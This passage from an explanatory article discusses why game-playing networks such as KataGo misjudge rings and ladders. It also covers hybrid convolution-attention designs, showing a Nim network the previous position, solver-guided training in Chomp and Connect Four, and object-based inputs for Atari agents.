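Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution isn't the cause of the weakness. Their result shows that other networks can have it too, but convolution could still contribute. The transformer needed far more search than KataGo to reach a similar level, so its network was much weaker, and its loss rate doesn't show how often an equally strong convolutional network would lose. Distance can't be the whole explanation either, because the transformer misjudged rings even on 11 × 11 boards. Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would solve the problem.

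### Combining convolution with attention

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* describes ResTNet, a network that alternates convolutional blocks, which handle local patterns, with transformer blocks, which connect distant parts of the board.

On 9 × 9 boards, the researchers trained several small networks by self-play and tested them against four of KataGo's networks. A purely convolutional network won 54.6% of its games, and a purely transformer one won 39.9%. The best mixture, with two convolutional blocks before each transformer block, won 60.8%. A mixture with a transformer block at each end and four convolutional blocks between them won 43.9%. The local assumption therefore helps in ordinary play, and the order of the blocks matters.

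For the full-size board, the researchers trained a ten-block convolutional network and a ten-block mixture on a million games between strong human players. They then took 24 of the cyclic adversary's games against KataGo and had each network play on from positions with a ring, 30 times per game:

| Test | Convolution only | Convolution and attention |
|---|---|---|
| Games lost to the cyclic adversary | 70.4% | 23.9% |
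| Squared error in predicting who will own the ring | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Ladders judged correctly | 59.2% | 80.0% |

The squared error reaches its maximum of 4 when a network predicts the wrong owner with full confidence. If every prediction were fully confident, errors of 2.58 and 1.07 would mean that the networks predicted the wrong owner about 65% and 27% of the time. These percentages are close to the shares of games the networks lost, which suggests that the mixture did better because it evaluated the rings more accurately.

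The 23.9% probably understates the mixture's weakness, because the adversary was trained against KataGo and not retrained for this opponent. Against the vision transformer, the adversary won occasionally before such retraining and regularly after it. The mixture also gave a wrong or unclear answer on a fifth of the ladders, although a few lines of ordinary code can read most ladders exactly.

Tseng and colleagues suspected self-play once they had ruled out convolution, but the full-size convolutional network in this experiment had learned from human games and still lost most of its games from ring positions. The network was fairly weak, so some of its losses may have had other causes. Still, the result suggests that a network can misjudge rings without self-play. Rarity is a better explanation, since large rings in danger are probably rare in human games too.

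### Showing a Nim program the previous position

In Nim, the designer knows exactly which rule the network has failed to learn, and can look for inputs that make that rule easier to learn. *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (Riis, 2024) starts with a proof about a simplified model of shallow networks with limited numerical precision. These networks belong to AC⁰, a class of circuits that can't compute parity for inputs of every size, so they can't play Nim perfectly on boards of every size when given only the current position.

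One way round this is to show the network the previous position as well. For example, heaps of 1, 3, 5 and 7 have a nim-sum of zero, so the player to move is losing. If the opponent reduces the heap of 7 to 4, the last two binary digits of that heap change (from 111 to 100), and the nim-sum becomes 011, or 3. The winning reply changes the same two digits in another heap, in this case by removing the whole heap of 3, which leaves 1, 5 and 4 with a nim-sum of zero.

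The player only has to compare two versions of one heap and find another heap that the same change would make smaller. This is just as easy with fifty heaps as with four, because the player never has to add up the whole board. *NIM* calls this a local "restoration" rule. In its demonstration, a network that saw only the current board stayed close to chance.

The rule works only if the nim-sum was zero before the opponent's move. The game that defeated Zhou and Riis's agent opened with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, which have a nim-sum of 9, and the opponent then reduced the 7 to 5. Reducing the heap of 3 to 1 would reverse the change in the nim-sum, but only back to 9, and the opponent would win by taking the heap of 9. The correct move is to take seven from the heap of 9, and the player has to consider the whole board to find it.

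The previous position can therefore help an agent keep a win once it has reached a zero position, but it can't help the agent reach one from an arbitrary position. In Zhou and Riis's terms, it helps more with becoming a champion than with becoming an expert.

Riis tested this idea with supervised learning, in which the network trains on correct answers, so the result doesn't show that self-play would discover the rule. He also proposes a network that works through the heaps one at a time and keeps a running total, but so far that design is only theoretical. He stresses that his proofs show what networks can represent, not that training will succeed.

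### Why the same idea failed in Chomp

Kong and colleagues tried a similar input in Chomp, giving an AlphaZero-style program the three most recent boards. In its own games, the program found the winning move in 48.3% of winnable positions on the 9 × 10 board and 46.3% on the 10 × 11 board. The plain version found it in 60.9% and 47.4%, so the extra boards didn't help and may have hurt.

Nim's heaps are independent, so the change in one heap shows how the nim-sum has changed. In Chomp, the remaining squares form a single shape, and the effect of removing a corner depends on what is left elsewhere, so seeing the previous board doesn't usually lead to a simple reply.

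On positions created by random moves, the version with three boards did even worse. On the smaller board, it chose a winning move in 6 of 34 cases, compared with 17 for the plain version. The recent history in these positions was also random, which may have misled a network that had learned to rely on it. Go networks make a similar mistake when they give too much weight to the last move.

### Training on a solver's moves

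Kong and colleagues had more success when they changed the training target. They added a term to the loss that rewards the policy network for choosing moves that an exact solver recommends:

$$L = L_{\text{policy}} + L_{\text{value}} + \lambda L_{\text{aux}}, \qquad L_{\text{aux}}(s) = -\sum_a q(a \mid s)\,\log p(a \mid s)$$

Here *p* is the policy network's probability for a move, *q* is the solver's target, and λ sets the weight of the new term. The target gives nearly all its weight to the best moves and the rest to the other legal ones. With 50 legal moves and one winning move, the winning move would get about 95%. The search and the value targets stayed the same, and the program had no access to the solver while playing.

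| Game | Best moves in its own games | Games without a mistake | Best moves in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | 100% | 60 of 60 | 29 of 35 (83%) |
| Connect Four | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 43 of 56 (77%) |

On the larger Chomp board, the program played 60 perfect games against itself but still missed the winning move in about a sixth of the random positions. In those games, the first player never made a mistake, so the second player never had a winning position. The games couldn't test how well the program would take advantage of an error. Kong and colleagues suggest that playing perfectly from the start can leave a program brittle in positions that perfect play never reaches.

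The gains were smaller in Connect Four. The share of best moves rose by about six percentage points in full games and by 18 in random positions, and the first mistake came about four moves later, but the program still made a mistake in every game. Kong and colleagues think Chomp benefits more because a winning move there often removes much of the board and makes the rest simpler. In Connect Four, they think, the difficulty is that many plausible moves remain and the solver also has to distinguish quick wins from slow ones.

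The method needs a solver, and anyone who has one can just play its moves. A 10 × 11 Chomp board has only about 353,000 positions, few enough for a computer to store the right answer for each. Go has no such solver, so the method can't fix KataGo.

It is mainly useful for diagnosing why the plain program makes errors on these boards. Both versions used the same network design, so the errors can't all come from the network being unable to represent good play. Much of the fault seems to lie in the targets that self-play produces, although Kong and colleagues caution that they haven't fully isolated this cause.

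### Giving Atari agents objects instead of pixels

Designers of video-game agents have tried to build in the idea that a game consists of objects. Separate software finds objects such as the ball and the paddles, and the agent receives a list of their positions and movements instead of the screen's pixels. Recolouring the ball then makes no difference to the agent, provided the software still recognises it.

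Schema Networks, the method behind the 2017 test in which researchers moved Breakout's paddle, learns rules for how objects affect one another and uses them to plan. It kept playing well after the paddle moved. The comparison with a pixel-based agent wasn't quite even, because the researchers gave Schema Networks the objects already identified.

Agents that receive objects as input can still learn shortcuts. Delfosse and colleagues gave their agents objects, and the agents still learned to follow the opponent's paddle in Pong. The researchers corrected this by removing that paddle from the inputs, which worked because they knew that a player can return the ball without watching the opponent. In a version of Pong where aiming away from the opponent helped, the same change would have removed information the agent needed.

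### When built-in knowledge hides an error

Built-in knowledge helps most when the designer knows which rule the network is missing. It can also make the remaining errors harder to find. For example, if a program averages over the eight orientations of a Go board, its answers for them always agree, so a test that compares them cannot expose a mistake.

An input can also be correct but omit important information. KataGo's ladder inputs miss ladders that arise only later, and the input that marks illegal recaptures has the same limit. In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones before the forbidden recapture arises, so the input doesn't yet mark it.

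A designer could try a similar repair for rings by having ordinary code count all of a group's liberties, whereas KataGo's inputs count only up to three. If the network counts some of a ring's liberties twice, this would give it the right number. The network would still have to judge how many moves the capture takes and whether the group inside the ring can be captured first, and the exact count would not help against the gift attack. Queen Mary University of London quotes Riis as saying that reducing blind spots may need methods that "capture abstract structure". For Nim, that structure fits in one line of arithmetic, but nobody has written down a comparably simple rule for when a group in Go is safe.
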